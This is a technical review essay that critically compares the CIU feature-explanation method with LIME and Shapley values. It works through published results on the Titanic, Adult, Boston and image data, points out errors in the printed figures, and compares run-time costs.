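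Some of these out-of-distribution inputs are rare, and others are impossible. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives as examples a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic and a birth date after graduation. In Främling's 2023 paper, the number of parents or children on board has a CI of 0.244 and a CU of 0 for the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic. CIU tries numbers up to the largest recorded for any passenger, but an eight-year-old can have at most two parents and no children on board. The CI value alone does not show whether the 0.244 comes from a boy travelling with his mother or from a boy with five children of his own.

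### One extreme value can reverse the sign

Suppose the model is y = x, its output range is fixed at 0 to 100, and the instance to be explained is x = 8. Nearly all the data lie between 0 and 10, but one record has the value 100.

| Range allowed for x | CI | CU | Contextual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.03 |

With the wide range, x controls the output completely and has a very poor value, while with the narrow range it hardly matters and has a good value. The model and the instance are the same in both rows, but the sign of the influence changes because the neutral midpoint moves from 50 to 5.

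The extreme record would barely change a Shapley value. If 999 records are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and one is at 100, the average is 5.095, so the Shapley value of x is 8 − 5.095 = 2.905, compared with 3 without the extreme record. Setting the reference utility to 0.051, the average as a share of the wide range, would correct the sign of the contextual influence but leave CI at 1 and CU at 0.08.

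### Capital gains in the Adult data

The Adult data set contains US census records, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Främling trained a gradient boosting model on it and averaged the CI of each feature over 500 random people, repeating this 50 times. He compared the results with average absolute Shapley values and with permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values among the records raises a model's error. Each figure is a feature's share of the total for all twelve features.

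| Feature | CI | Shapley values | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 29.9% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Capital loss | 17.2% | 5.0% | 8.2% |

Främling explains the high CI shares by pointing to the input-output plots, where a good value for either feature greatly increases the predicted probability of a high income.

The rival explanation is that few people have such values. The largest capital gain in the data is $99,999, which *Quantitative methods in finance* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) identifies as a cap also used to record any larger gain. Only 159 people have this value, and all of them earn more than $50,000. The next largest gain is $41,310. CIU still tries $99,999 for everyone because it always tests both ends of the range. More than half of its random values also fall between $41,310 and $99,999, where there are no records.

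Both explanations can be true. A huge capital gain would probably raise almost anyone's predicted probability, but a nurse with no investments learns little from that.

In the permutation column, race gets 7.6% even though its CI and Shapley shares are both zero, so 7.6% seems to be the score of a feature that the model ignores. The software presumably divides the error after shuffling by the error before, which gives 1 when nothing changes. Subtracting 7.6 points from every feature and rescaling gives roughly 27% for capital gain and 7% for capital loss. On this reading, permutation importance nearly agrees with CI about capital gain, and the claim of exaggeration is much stronger for capital loss.

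Repeating the CIU calculation with a lower maximum gain would help show how much CI depends on that maximum. CI would hardly fall if the predicted probability is already high at a gain that many people have.

### Främling's three cases

Främling distinguishes three cases of out-of-distribution behaviour:

1. **Predictable behaviour.** The model's outputs stay within the proper limits even for unrealistic inputs. Främling considers this harmless. His 2024 paper gives linear discriminant analysis, random forests, gradient boosting and the neural network from his thesis as examples.
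2. **Unpredictable behaviour.** The outputs may go beyond those limits. CIU's usual sampling is then unsuitable, and Främling suggests using only inputs that are "sufficiently" close to the training data.
3. **Detectable instability.** A CI or CU outside the range from 0 to 1 shows that the model has exceeded its permitted outputs. The user could remove the samples responsible or correct the model, for instance with the artificial training cases that he proposed in his thesis and called pseudo-examples.

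Both papers leave the remedies for unpredictable and unstable models to further research.

The warning sign for instability will rarely appear. In py-ciu, CU always stays between 0 and 1, and so does CI for a classifier. Only a model that predicts a quantity can produce the warning sign, when its outputs span more than the whole output range.

CI and CU values can look normal and still imply an impossible result. For one person in the Adult data with an 86.3% predicted probability of a high income, Främling's 2023 paper reports a CI of 0.241 and a CU of 0.218 for capital gain. With those values, a better capital gain could add 0.241 × (1 − 0.218) = 0.19 to the probability, bringing it to 1.05. Either one of the printed numbers is wrong or the numbers belong to different cases.

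### Do LIME and SHAP have the same problem?

Främling replies that LIME and Kernel SHAP face similar difficulties, and recent tests support him. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, ran LIME on six features of the Adult data with its binning switched off. A detector flagged 35.9% of the artificial people LIME generated as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real people set aside for the test, though only 0.2% of the artificial people were physically impossible.

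Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example for SHAP in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They explained a linear regression with interaction terms on the Boston Housing data, where house values are in thousands of dollars. For a house with a predicted value of 6, the property tax rate got a SHAP score of 448. The calculation had combined this house's features with those of other houses, and the model predicted a value of about −1,000 for one of these combinations.

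But the consequences differ, because SHAP averages its outputs and CIU keeps only the extremes. If 99 predictions are 20 and one is −1,000, the average falls by about 10, while the minimum falls by 1,020. However, a CIU search that found −1,000 for this house would give a CI of more than 22, so the user would at least know that something was wrong.

CIU also has an advantage when it explains single features, since each artificial input differs from a real case in only one value. It loses this advantage with intermediate concepts, which group several features. For the "garage" group in the Ames housing data, py-ciu combines the smallest garage area with the largest number of cars. When the features in a group are correlated, the search therefore includes combinations that are unlikely in real data.

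### Are tree-based models safe?

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree returns an average of training cases. A forest that predicts house prices therefore can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data. Gradient boosting can, because it adds the outputs of its trees.

Suppose the training houses have a garage, a garden or neither, and are worth 1, 1 and 0. If each tree uses only one feature, enough rounds of boosting will produce the model

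f = garage + garden.

This fits the training houses perfectly, but it predicts 2 for a house with both a garage and a garden. If the output range of 0 to 1 came from the training data, the two features would have a joint CI of 2. So gradient boosting does not always belong among Främling's predictable models. A boosted classifier converts the sum into a probability, which keeps the output between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it more reliable.

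Outputs can also be meaningless even when they are well within their limits. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, generated 200 points whose outcome depended only on x₁ and a little noise. A second feature, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but was strongly correlated with x₁. They trained a random forest on these points and repeated the experiment 100 times.

Where data were plentiful, the forest's predictions correctly depended on x₁. Almost no points had a high x₁ and a low x₂, or the reverse. In those regions, each tree averaged training points from one of two distant corners, one with a similar x₁ and the other with a similar x₂. Changing x₂ therefore changed the prediction, which made this irrelevant feature look important. The same error appeared in the forest's input-output plots, so it would affect CI as well.

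The forest does respond to x₂, so a CI above zero describes the model correctly. However, much of that response occurs for inputs that hardly ever arise, and someone reading the explanation of their own case would not know that.

Standard trees also don't indicate when they are extrapolating. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes their predictions as constant outside the training data, because each final branch returns a single value. It proposes trees whose predictions become more uncertain as inputs move away from the training data. A CIU search on such a model could ignore the most uncertain outputs.

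The effect of unrealistic inputs seems to vary in practice. Borgonovo and colleagues found that they affected a random forest on the Boston data much less than they affected the regression. In a simulation with two strongly correlated features, though, the forest's importance scores for those features were higher than they would be if the features were independent, even though their true importance was far lower. Both tests used permutation importance, so they are only indirect evidence about CI.

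### Keeping the inputs realistic

One remedy is to try only combinations that resemble real data. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires an additional model of what real data look like, and someone has to check that model too.

A simple version for CIU would use values from similar cases. To explain the ten-year-old's record, it could find the 150 customers most similar in other respects and try only the incomes those customers have. Burger tested this kind of sampling on the Adult data, though not with CIU, by drawing whole records from a person's 150 nearest neighbours. None of these records broke a physical limit. Adding random noise to five numerical features broke a limit in about 73% of cases, usually by making a capital gain or loss negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better.

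CIU avoids negative capital gains when it takes its limits from the data, but it can still produce unrealistic combinations, especially when inputs are strongly correlated. In a set of breast cancer measurements, the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, 66% of the results were unusual, compared with 12% when the noise followed the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both figures were about 7%.

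Hooker and Mentch suggest limiting each input-output curve to values that are plausible given the other features. This would give CIU a realistic minimum and maximum directly, but the plausible range usually has to be estimated.

Borgonovo and colleagues have another way to keep inputs realistic when computing permutation importance. They convert each feature to a standard scale based on its ranks, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. In the Boston regression, this cut the importance of one zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. Another of their methods gave 54, so the result depends heavily on the definition of "realistic".

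Some researchers reject artificial inputs altogether. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, argue that a valid explanation must use unmodified data. LIME and the usual SHAP estimates fail this standard, and CIU would too. Li and Ting's method, DFAX, checks whether a feature's value is more common among cases the model puts in the same class than among other cases. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) calculates Shapley values only from real records, by comparing a case with similar ones.

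Like conditional Shapley values, both methods can give a score to a feature that the model ignores. They also can't show what the model would do with a combination of values that nobody in the data has. Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP address a different question, how the model behaves over all possible inputs, but they think this question has few practical uses. It may be the main question for an applicant who wants to know what would happen if they earned more, or for an auditor looking for ways to trick the model. Burger considers such hypothetical inputs legitimate as long as their use is disclosed in the explanation.

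Realistic sampling also changes the meaning of CI. If the number of cars in a garage almost determines its area, the realistic range of areas is narrow, and area would get a CI near 0 even in a model that relies on it heavily. CIU could therefore report one CI for the full range and another for the realistic range. For y = x, with a realistic range a tenth as wide as the full range, these would be 1 and 0.1, and readers could see from the difference that most of the importance comes from rare values.

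## What the direct comparisons on data and images found

Främling has published three studies in which CIU, LIME and Shapley values explain the same predictions. CIU and Shapley values usually gave similar influence scores, while LIME's scores usually differed from both. But much of the disagreement comes from LIME's bins and from different baselines, and some of the printed numbers can't be right.

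### Iris, Boston and Titanic

In 2021, Främling and colleagues took one case from each of three standard data sets. One co-author, Martin Jullum, had worked on better ways of estimating Shapley values, so the team knew the rival method well. They judged each explanation by two criteria:

- It should fit the output. A high output should come with a strongly positive total influence, and a low output with a negative one.
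- It should match the observed behaviour of the model.

The iris flower was a versicolor. The model, a random forest, gave versicolor a probability of 1 and the other two species 0. Contextual influence and Shapley values were almost identical. LIME failed the first criterion because it gave the flower's petal width a clearly positive score for setosa, which had a probability of 0.

LIME's bins probably caused this. The flower's petals are 1.3 cm wide, but LIME gives one score to all widths between 0.3 and 1.3 cm, and the narrow petals at the lower end of that range are typical of setosa. LIME's own measure of fit also suggested that its explanations were unreliable. Its R², which is 1 when the linear model reproduces the black box perfectly, was below 0.1 for all three species.

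The Boston case was a district with a predicted home value of 49.7 thousand dollars, against an average of 22.5. CIU and Shapley values passed both criteria. The paper lists four faults in LIME's explanation:

- LIME put the district's location on the Charles River first, which the paper calls "a clear error".
- It put the percentage of lower-status residents only third, while CIU and Shapley values put it first. (The paper's chart shows it second for LIME.)
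- It gave the number of rooms a high positive score, although 6.7 is only a middling value on the input-output plot.
- It gave the crime rate a strongly negative score, although 5.7 is a good value on the plot.

The complaints about rooms and crime are unfair. The labels on LIME's chart show that the district is in the highest quarter of the data for both number of rooms and crime rate. The plot for crime makes 5.7 look good because the highest rate in the data is almost 90. LIME compared the district with other districts, while the plot compares it with the extremes. The complaint about the river may be justified, but the paper shows no plot for that feature. CIU and Shapley values also rank the river feature differently, ninth of 13 by CI and fourth by Shapley value.

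The Titanic case was the eight-year-old boy, with a 61% chance of survival. The paper faults Shapley values on both criteria, first because nearly all the scores are positive. But only about a third of the people on board survived, so the boy's Shapley values have to add up to nearly +0.3, and the criterion requires a positive total when the output is above average.

The second objection is that Shapley values greatly overestimate the influence of age. The evidence is a set of input-output plots, which the paper calls the "CIU ground truth" when it discusses the iris and Boston cases. CI and CU are read from these plots, so CIU can't fail this test. A Shapley value averages over many combinations of known and unknown features, so a single curve can't show whether it is accurate. The objection therefore shows only that the two methods measure different things.

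The paper also defines a ground truth for Shapley values, a fair division of the difference from the average output, but doesn't check the boy's scores against it.

### Functions with known answers

Främling's 2022 tests avoid some of these problems because the models are simple formulas. He ran all three methods with their default settings on the linear model y = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, a step-shaped function like the ones rules produce, and the sombrero. Each cell below gives the scores for x₁ and x₂. Contextual influence is on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

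| Function and inputs | Output | LIME | Shapley value | Contextual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (0.7, 0.8) | 0.77 | 0.040, 0.331 | 0.065, 0.208 | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Linear (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.054, −0.097 | 0.007, −0.021 | 0, 0 |
| Rules (0.7, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.285, −0.117 | 0.218, −0.046 | 0.30, 0 |
| Sombrero (−7.5, −1.5) | 0.128 | −0.019, 0.010 | 0.061, 0.032 | −0.078, 0.09 |

The rule-based function shows that influence scores can miss a feature's importance. All three influence scores rank x₁ first, although x₂ has the higher CI (0.8 against 0.6). The influence of x₂ is zero only because its current value is exactly neutral.

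LIME's fit for the linear model was only 0.5 at (0.7, 0.8) and 0.06 at (0.5, 0.5). Främling writes that this happened "for some reason". The bins explain it well. An input of 0.8 falls in the top bin, from 0.75 to 1. Values inside that bin average 0.875 and values outside it average 0.375, so LIME's coefficient should be about

0.7 × (0.875 − 0.375) = 0.35,

close to the printed 0.331. An input of 0.5 falls in the bin from 0.25 to 0.5, where values average 0.375, against 0.542 elsewhere. This gives −0.05 for x₁ and −0.12 for x₂, again close to the printed scores. The fit is poor because there are both higher and lower values outside a middle bin, so being inside it says little about the output. Without distance weights, the same calculation gives fits of 0.48 and 0.06.

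So LIME's scores at (0.5, 0.5) are not just random noise around zero, as Främling suggests. In his later linear model with four inputs of 0.5, LIME's scores did average almost zero, perhaps because 0.5 lies on the border between two bins and didn't always fall on the same side.

The nonlinear function in Främling's 2023 study gives a clearer example. Its last part is 2x₄⁴ − 1.5x₄², which at x₄ = 0.81 contributes −0.123, slightly less than its average of −0.1. Contextual influence (−0.075) and the Shapley value (−0.040) are both negative, but LIME's score is +0.216. Over the whole bin from 0.75 to 1, this part averages 0.064, compared with −0.155 elsewhere. The difference of 0.219 is close to LIME's score, so the score describes the bin accurately but has the wrong sign for x₄ = 0.81. The bins can be switched off, as Burger did in his test on the Adult data, so these results count against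 LIME's default settings more than against local linear models.

For the sombrero function, CIU and Shapley values give x₁ opposite signs. As x₁ varies, the output ranges from −0.217 to 0.664. The midpoint of that range is 0.22, but the average output is about 0.09 because most of the curve lies in the sombrero's low brim. The current output of 0.128 is below the midpoint, so CIU gives x₁ a negative influence, but it is above the average, so the Shapley value is positive.

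The Shapley estimates for the sombrero are also inaccurate. The exact Shapley values, averaged over the whole square, are about 0.03 for x₁ and 0.08 for x₂, but the software estimated 0.061 and 0.032. Sampling error seems to have reversed the order of the two features. Contextual influence and the exact Shapley values both give x₂ the more favourable effect.

### The Titanic scores from 2023

Främling used the same boy as an example again in 2023, with a new random forest that gave the boy a 63.6% chance of survival. The scores are averages over 50 runs.

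| Feature | CI | CU | Contextual influence (printed) | Contextual influence (halved) | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.637 | 0.899 | 0.508 | 0.254 | 0.749 | 0.203 |
| Sex | 0.334 | 0 | −0.334 | −0.167 | −0.070 | −0.419 |
| Siblings or spouses | 0.256 | 0.992 | 0.252 | 0.126 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Parents or children | 0.244 | 0 | −0.244 | −0.122 | −0.011 | 0.023 |
| Class | 0.212 | 0.698 | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.116 | 0.030 |
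| Fare | 0.210 | 0.373 | −0.060 | −0.030 | −0.056 | 0.090 |
| Port of embarkation | 0.074 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.096 |

The printed contextual influences are twice what the paper's formula gives. For age, the formula gives 0.637 × (0.899 − 0.5) = 0.254, but the printed value is 0.508, which is above the paper's stated maximum of 0.5. The table for the Adult data has the same error, with a highest score of 0.520, but the table for the nonlinear function does not. Comparing the columns as printed therefore makes CIU's influences look much stronger than they are.

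The scores for the boy's sex differ widely, which makes sense because each method measures something different. CI shows that the model would give a girl in his place a chance of survival 0.334 higher. The Shapley value measures how much learning that he is male changes the expected output. About 22% of the people on board were female, so in an additive model this would lower the expected output by about 0.22 × 0.334 = 0.07, which matches the size of the printed score. LIME's −0.419 is probably close to the average gap between men and women across the artificial passengers, most of whom are adults.

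Främling concludes that Shapley values "over-emphasize" age and that LIME over-emphasizes sex. The evidence about age is weak because the seven Shapley values add up to 0.754, which is impossible. The axis of the 2021 chart for the same boy has no mark beyond 0.4, so age must have scored well below its 2023 value of 0.749. An error in the 2023 scores is more likely than a general tendency of Shapley values to over-emphasize age.

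The baselines also differed. Contextual influence treated a CU of 0.5 as neutral, while Shapley values started from the average prediction. In 2024, Främling set the reference utility to the average survival probability, 0.32, so that CIU would use the same reference as SHAP. But SHAP's baseline is an output, while the reference utility is a position within the range of outputs that one feature can produce. When only the boy's sex changes, his chance of survival ranges from 0.636 to 0.970, so a reference utility of 0.32 makes the neutral output 0.74. No reference utility between 0 and 1 could match SHAP's baseline here, because the output never falls to the average.

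### The Adult case and the global rankings

For the Adult data, Främling explains the prediction for a 27-year-old with an 86.3% predicted probability of a high income. He writes that he chose this person because their capital gain is among the best possible, which makes it the most important and most influential feature. In the table, however, capital gain has a CI of 0.241, well below marital status at 0.520, and a poor CU of 0.218. Its influence is negative by all three methods.

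The table probably describes a different person, because its values for capital gain and capital loss would each allow an 86.3% probability to rise above 100%.

The Shapley values can't be right for any person, because they add up to 0.829. About a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes, so no prediction can be more than about 0.75 above average. Främling writes that Shapley values over-emphasize the strongest features here "in the same way" as with age on the Titanic, but both observations rest on impossibly high totals.

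Främling also compared global importance, which is a feature's importance over many cases. For the nonlinear function, average CI, average absolute Shapley value and permutation importance all put the features in the same order. He writes that they agree for the Titanic as well, but they don't:

| Feature | Permutation importance | CI | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.479 |
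| Class | 0.163 | 0.254 | 0.185 |
| Age | 0.157 | 0.227 | 0.142 |
| Fare | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.107 |
| Port of embarkation | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| Siblings or spouses | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Parents or children | 0.089 | 0.029 | 0.017 |

CI ranks class above sex, while the other two measures rank sex first. The gap is about four times the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap may come from how CI is defined. Class has several categories, including different kinds of crew, and the more values a feature has, the more likely it is that one of them gives an extreme output.

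Främling finds the Shapley figure of 0.479 for sex "surprisingly high". However, permutation importance seems to give even unused features a positive score, as it did for race in the Adult data. If the number of parents or children hardly matters to this model, subtracting its score from all seven features' scores and rescaling should correct for this. That raises the permutation share for sex to about 0.41, which is much closer to the Shapley figure than to the CI figure.

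The CI column also adds up to 1, although average CI values need not, so these figures seem to be shares of a total. Främling compares the boy's CI of 0.637 for age with the global figure of 0.227 to show that age matters more for a child, but the two figures should be in the same units. Age's share of the boy's seven CI values is 0.32, which still supports the conclusion, though the difference is much smaller.

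### Is CIU's fidelity guaranteed?

In 2020, Främling argued that CIU avoids the fidelity problems of most other methods because it doesn't build an intermediate model. In 2022, Främling called CIU's fidelity "guaranteed" and said it depends only on how accurately the search finds the lowest and highest outputs.

This is correct about LIME. CIU calculates every number in its explanation from outputs that the model produced, whereas a LIME coefficient comes from a line fitted to many outputs, which may not pass through any of them.

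The tests on known functions also support it. In the nonlinear function, x₃² can vary from 0 to 1 and the whole output varies by 3.115, so the CI of x₃ should be 1 / 3.115 = 0.321, which is what the software gave. The exact values for the other three features are 0.300, 0.129 and 0.251, and the software gave 0.300, 0.128 and 0.251.

As long as the input limits and the total output range are right, a reported CI may be too low but never too high, because a search can miss an extreme output but can't find one that the model doesn't produce. CU can be wrong in either direction, since missing the highest output makes it too high and missing the lowest makes it too low.

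But Främling and colleagues write that enough samples can similarly guarantee that Shapley values are faithful to their own definition. Shapley values also come straight from the model's outputs when calculated exactly. The practical difference is the amount of computation. CIU needs to search one curve per feature, while the number of combinations behind a Shapley value doubles with each extra feature. This mattered in the sombrero example, where CIU's maximum for x₁ was off by 0.001 and the Shapley estimates were in the wrong order.

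Accurate CI and CU values can still mislead readers. For the bank that accepts either a high income or a guarantor, CIU correctly gives both features a CI of 0 when the applicant has both, yet a reader could conclude that neither matters. CI and CU accurately summarise the input-output plot if the search is good enough, but how well they describe the model depends on how much of its behaviour that plot shows.

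### CIU for images

Changing one pixel of a photograph rarely affects how a model classifies it. *ciu.image* (Främling, Knapič and Malhi, 2021) therefore divides an image into super-pixels, which are segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It makes one segment transparent at a time and runs the classifier again. An image with 50 segments needs 51 runs, one for the original and one for each segment.

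An image segment is either visible or hidden, so its CU can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives an image a 0.50 probability of showing a cat. If hiding the ear lowers this to 0.45, the ear has a CI of 0.05 and a CU of 1. If hiding a patch of carpet raises it to 0.52, the carpet has a CI of 0.02 and a CU of 0. CU shows only whether a segment raises or lowers the probability, so CI and CU together contain the same information as one signed score. For images, CIU therefore loses its main advantage over LIME and Shapley values.

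The paper compares CIU with LIME on a few pictures. A standard model gave a photograph of a kitten a 0.489 probability of being an Egyptian cat, 0.152 of being a tabby and 0.103 of being a tiger cat. CIU highlighted different segments for each breed, while LIME highlighted largely the same segments for all three, with fewer for the two less likely breeds. For a picture of a dog playing a guitar, the paper leaves the two methods unranked because judging such explanations is subjective.

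Its other example is a model that looks for bleeding in pictures from a capsule camera that patients swallow. Hiding one segment at a time doesn't work well here, because if there is blood in two places, hiding one leaves the other visible and the result stays the same. This is the OR problem again. Främling and colleagues solve it with an "inverse" option that hides everything except the segment of interest. But the model then has to classify an almost empty picture, which is unlike anything in its training data.

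With this option, CIU picked out segments that matched the known areas of bleeding, although the paper gives no measure of how closely they matched. With its default settings, LIME produced no explanation for images without bleeding and for many images with bleeding. The explanations it did produce usually had a fit below 0.001.

### Does the choice of method matter for images?

A method for explaining images consists of several steps, and a good result may come from any of them. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested the steps separately. They combined the formulas of five methods with different ways of dividing the image, choosing which segments to hide, and assigning scores to segments or single pixels. Besides CIU, LIME and SHAP, they used two methods based on averages:

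- *Prediction Difference Analysis* (PDA) scores a segment by how far the output falls, on average, when the segment is hidden.
- *Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations* (RISE) uses the average output when the segment is visible.

This gave more than 300 combinations. Pihlgren and Främling tested them on 1,000 photographs with three image classifiers, which took nearly a billion model runs.

The image comparison measured the quality of explanations by covering up each photograph in steps. If an explanation is good, covering the least influential pixels first should hardly change the prediction, while covering the most influential first should quickly lower it. The score is the average prediction in the first test minus the average in the second, in percentage points, so higher is better.

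| Segments hidden in each run | Runs per image | CIU | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All but one | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random selection | 50 | – | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random selection | 400 | – | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random selection | 4,000 or 8,000 | – | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

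The ties in the top two rows follow from the algebra. When each segment is hidden or shown alone only once, each formula uses just one changed output per segment, so all five put the segments in the same order. The test uses only that order, so CIU couldn't have done better or worse than SHAP under these conditions.

Pihlgren and Främling didn't run CIU with random selections. CIU treats a combination of segments as an intermediate concept and scores the group rather than each segment. The other methods gained about ten points from thousands of random runs, and nobody knows whether a version of CIU could do the same.

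Every method also did better with segments based on colour instead of a square grid, and with scores for single pixels instead of whole segments. SHAP rose from 14.5 to 18.3, RISE from 15.9 to 18.8 and CIU from 11.7 to 16.8. CIU's averages are lower because they leave out the random selections. With the same kind of segments and scoring, the average scores of the four methods other than CIU never differed by more than 1.4 points. The paper's title therefore says that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice of method.

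The number of random runs had the largest effect on the results, though the paper's title doesn't mention it. The choice of method can also matter a lot when there are few runs. With 50 runs, PDA and RISE scored 16.0, while LIME and SHAP scored 6.8.

The finding weakens earlier claims that one method explains images better than another, including CIU's apparent advantage over LIME. The CIU and LIME packages divided the pictures the same way but hid different combinations of segments, so that advantage may have little to do with their formulas. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether a high score on their test means people find an explanation useful.

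### Comparisons by independent groups

Few researchers without ties to Främling have tested CIU. Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021) compared it with SHAP and four other tools in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* José Ribeiro, the lead author, is not the Ribeiro who introduced LIME. They trained two tree-based models on each of 41 data sets and had every tool rank the features by global importance. On one group of 21, most of the rankings had little or nothing in common. On another group of 17, agreement varied widely, and some tools ranked features in nearly opposite orders.

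The study had no known correct ranking to compare against, so it can't show which tools were wrong. It lists CIU as a method for global rankings that can't explain single predictions, although CIU was designed to explain them. It also uses only CI, on the grounds that CI and CU rank features in the same order. But in Främling's Titanic table, the port of embarkation has the highest CU and the lowest CI. The study may therefore not have measured CI and CU as Främling defines them.

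Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, used the same six tools to explain a model that predicts homicides in the Brazilian city of Belém. They compared the tools' rankings with those of six human experts and found about 48% agreement. This figure combines all the tools, so it does not show how closely CIU agreed with the experts. Expert rankings are also a poor test of fidelity, because they reflect what the experts know about crime, while an explanation is supposed to describe the model.

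Ribeiro Filho and colleagues also describe a study closer to Främling's comparisons. In *XAI for intrusion detection system*, Hariharan, Rejimol Robinson and colleagues (2023) applied CIU, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance to a model that detects attacks on computer networks, and compared the accuracy, consistency and stability of the explanations.

Other researchers mention CIU without testing it much. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives it one paragraph and includes worked examples on the Adult data for LIME and SHAP but not for CIU. *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?* (2024) lists CIU's global ranking as "deprecated" and tests other tools instead.

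## Speed and stability from run to run

In 2021, Främling and colleagues called CIU "intuitively a more light-weight method" than Shapley values because it changes only one feature at a time. They left measuring the speed to later work and noted that it also depends on how each method is programmed. In Främling's 2023 timings, CIU was between 2 and 57 times as fast. The number of times each method runs the model explains only about a twofold difference in speed.

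### Counting model runs

The number of model runs CIU needs is about the number of features times the number of samples per feature. With ten features and the default of 100 samples per feature, that is about 1,000 runs.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's expected output for every subset of the features. Software usually estimates each expected output by averaging over a set of real cases, called background rows. The table assumes 100 samples per feature and 100 background rows.

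| Features | CIU | Subsets | Exact Shapley values | Sampled Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 16 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | 4,000 |

The last column is for the sampling method in iml, the R package that Främling used. The method takes 100 samples by default, according to R Documentation's *Prediction explanations with game theory*. To estimate the Shapley value of feature i, it puts the features in a random order for each sample and picks a random background row. Features ordered before i keep the values of the case being explained, and those after it take the row's values. The model runs once with the case's value for feature i and once with the row's. The estimate is the average difference between the two outputs across all samples.

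This takes two runs per sample and feature, twice as many as CIU. Greenwell's *Package 'fastshap'* describes a variant that switches the features one after another from the row's values to the case's values. Each output is used in two comparisons, so this variant needs about as many runs as CIU.

Kernel SHAP saves runs in another way, by fitting all the scores together, so the result for one subset helps to estimate every feature's score. According to the SHAP documentation, the default number of subsets is twice the number of features plus 2,048. For ten features the default is 2,068, but only 1,024 subsets exist, so the software can try them all. For 100 features the default is 2,248. That means 2,248 runs with a single background row and 224,800 with 100 background rows, compared with 10,000 for CIU, so which method needs fewer runs depends on the settings.

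The choice of subsets also affects accuracy. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), the improvement to Kernel SHAP that raises accuracy most is paired sampling, which evaluates each subset together with its complement, the subset of all the other features. This works because Shapley values depend only on the differences within such pairs. For the refused loan applicant, half the difference between the predictions with both features known and with neither known is (0.20 − 0.60) / 2 = −0.20. Half the difference between the predictions with only income known and with only debt known is (0.40 − 0.50) / 2 = −0.05. These add up to income's Shapley value of −0.25.

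### How TreeSHAP avoids the subsets

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees. It reads the trees directly instead of running the model on artificial cases.

The lending model can serve as an example, written as a tree that splits first on income and then, for low incomes only, on debt. It has three leaves (end points). When a feature is unknown, the usual version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. Half of all applicants reach the high-income leaf, which has the value 0.80, so this leaf adds 0.40 to the expected output as long as income is unknown. Once the applicant's low income is known, it adds nothing. Income therefore gets −0.40 from this leaf. The same calculation for the other leaves gives:

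| Leaf | Value | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.60 | +0.075 | −0.225 |
| Low income, high debt | 0.20 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Total | | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The totals are the applicant's Shapley values. Adding up the leaves is justified by additivity, the condition that Kumar and colleagues criticized as merely convenient. A leaf involves only the features on the path to it, and TreeSHAP handles the subsets of those few features together instead of listing them. Sarpong and Commey give TreeSHAP's running time as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. This formula does not include the total number of features.

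Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the usual version of TreeSHAP can explain two trees differently even when they always give the same outputs. CIU gives both trees the same explanation if it tries the same inputs on each, because it uses only the outputs.

### The 2023 timings

Främling timed the calculation of global importance, which averages CI or absolute Shapley values over many cases. He used 1,000 random cases for each of the two known functions and 500 for each real data set, and repeated everything 50 times. The times are in seconds.

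| Model | Features | Rows of data | CI | Shapley values | Ratio | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 4 | 194,481 | 713 | 27,786 | 39 | 1,460 |
| Non-linear function | 4 | 194,481 | 618 | 35,501 | 57 | 1,861 |
| Titanic | 7 | 2,179 | 6,463 | 15,009 | 2.3 | 203 |
| Adult | 12 | 30,162 | 3,314 | 25,111 | 7.6 | 1,291 |

CI was faster than Shapley values in every test. Främling calls it "orders of magnitude faster", which is accurate for the two functions but not for the Titanic data. Permutation importance was about 32 times as fast as CI on the Titanic data and 2.6 times as fast on the Adult data, but it can't explain single predictions. The study includes no times for LIME.

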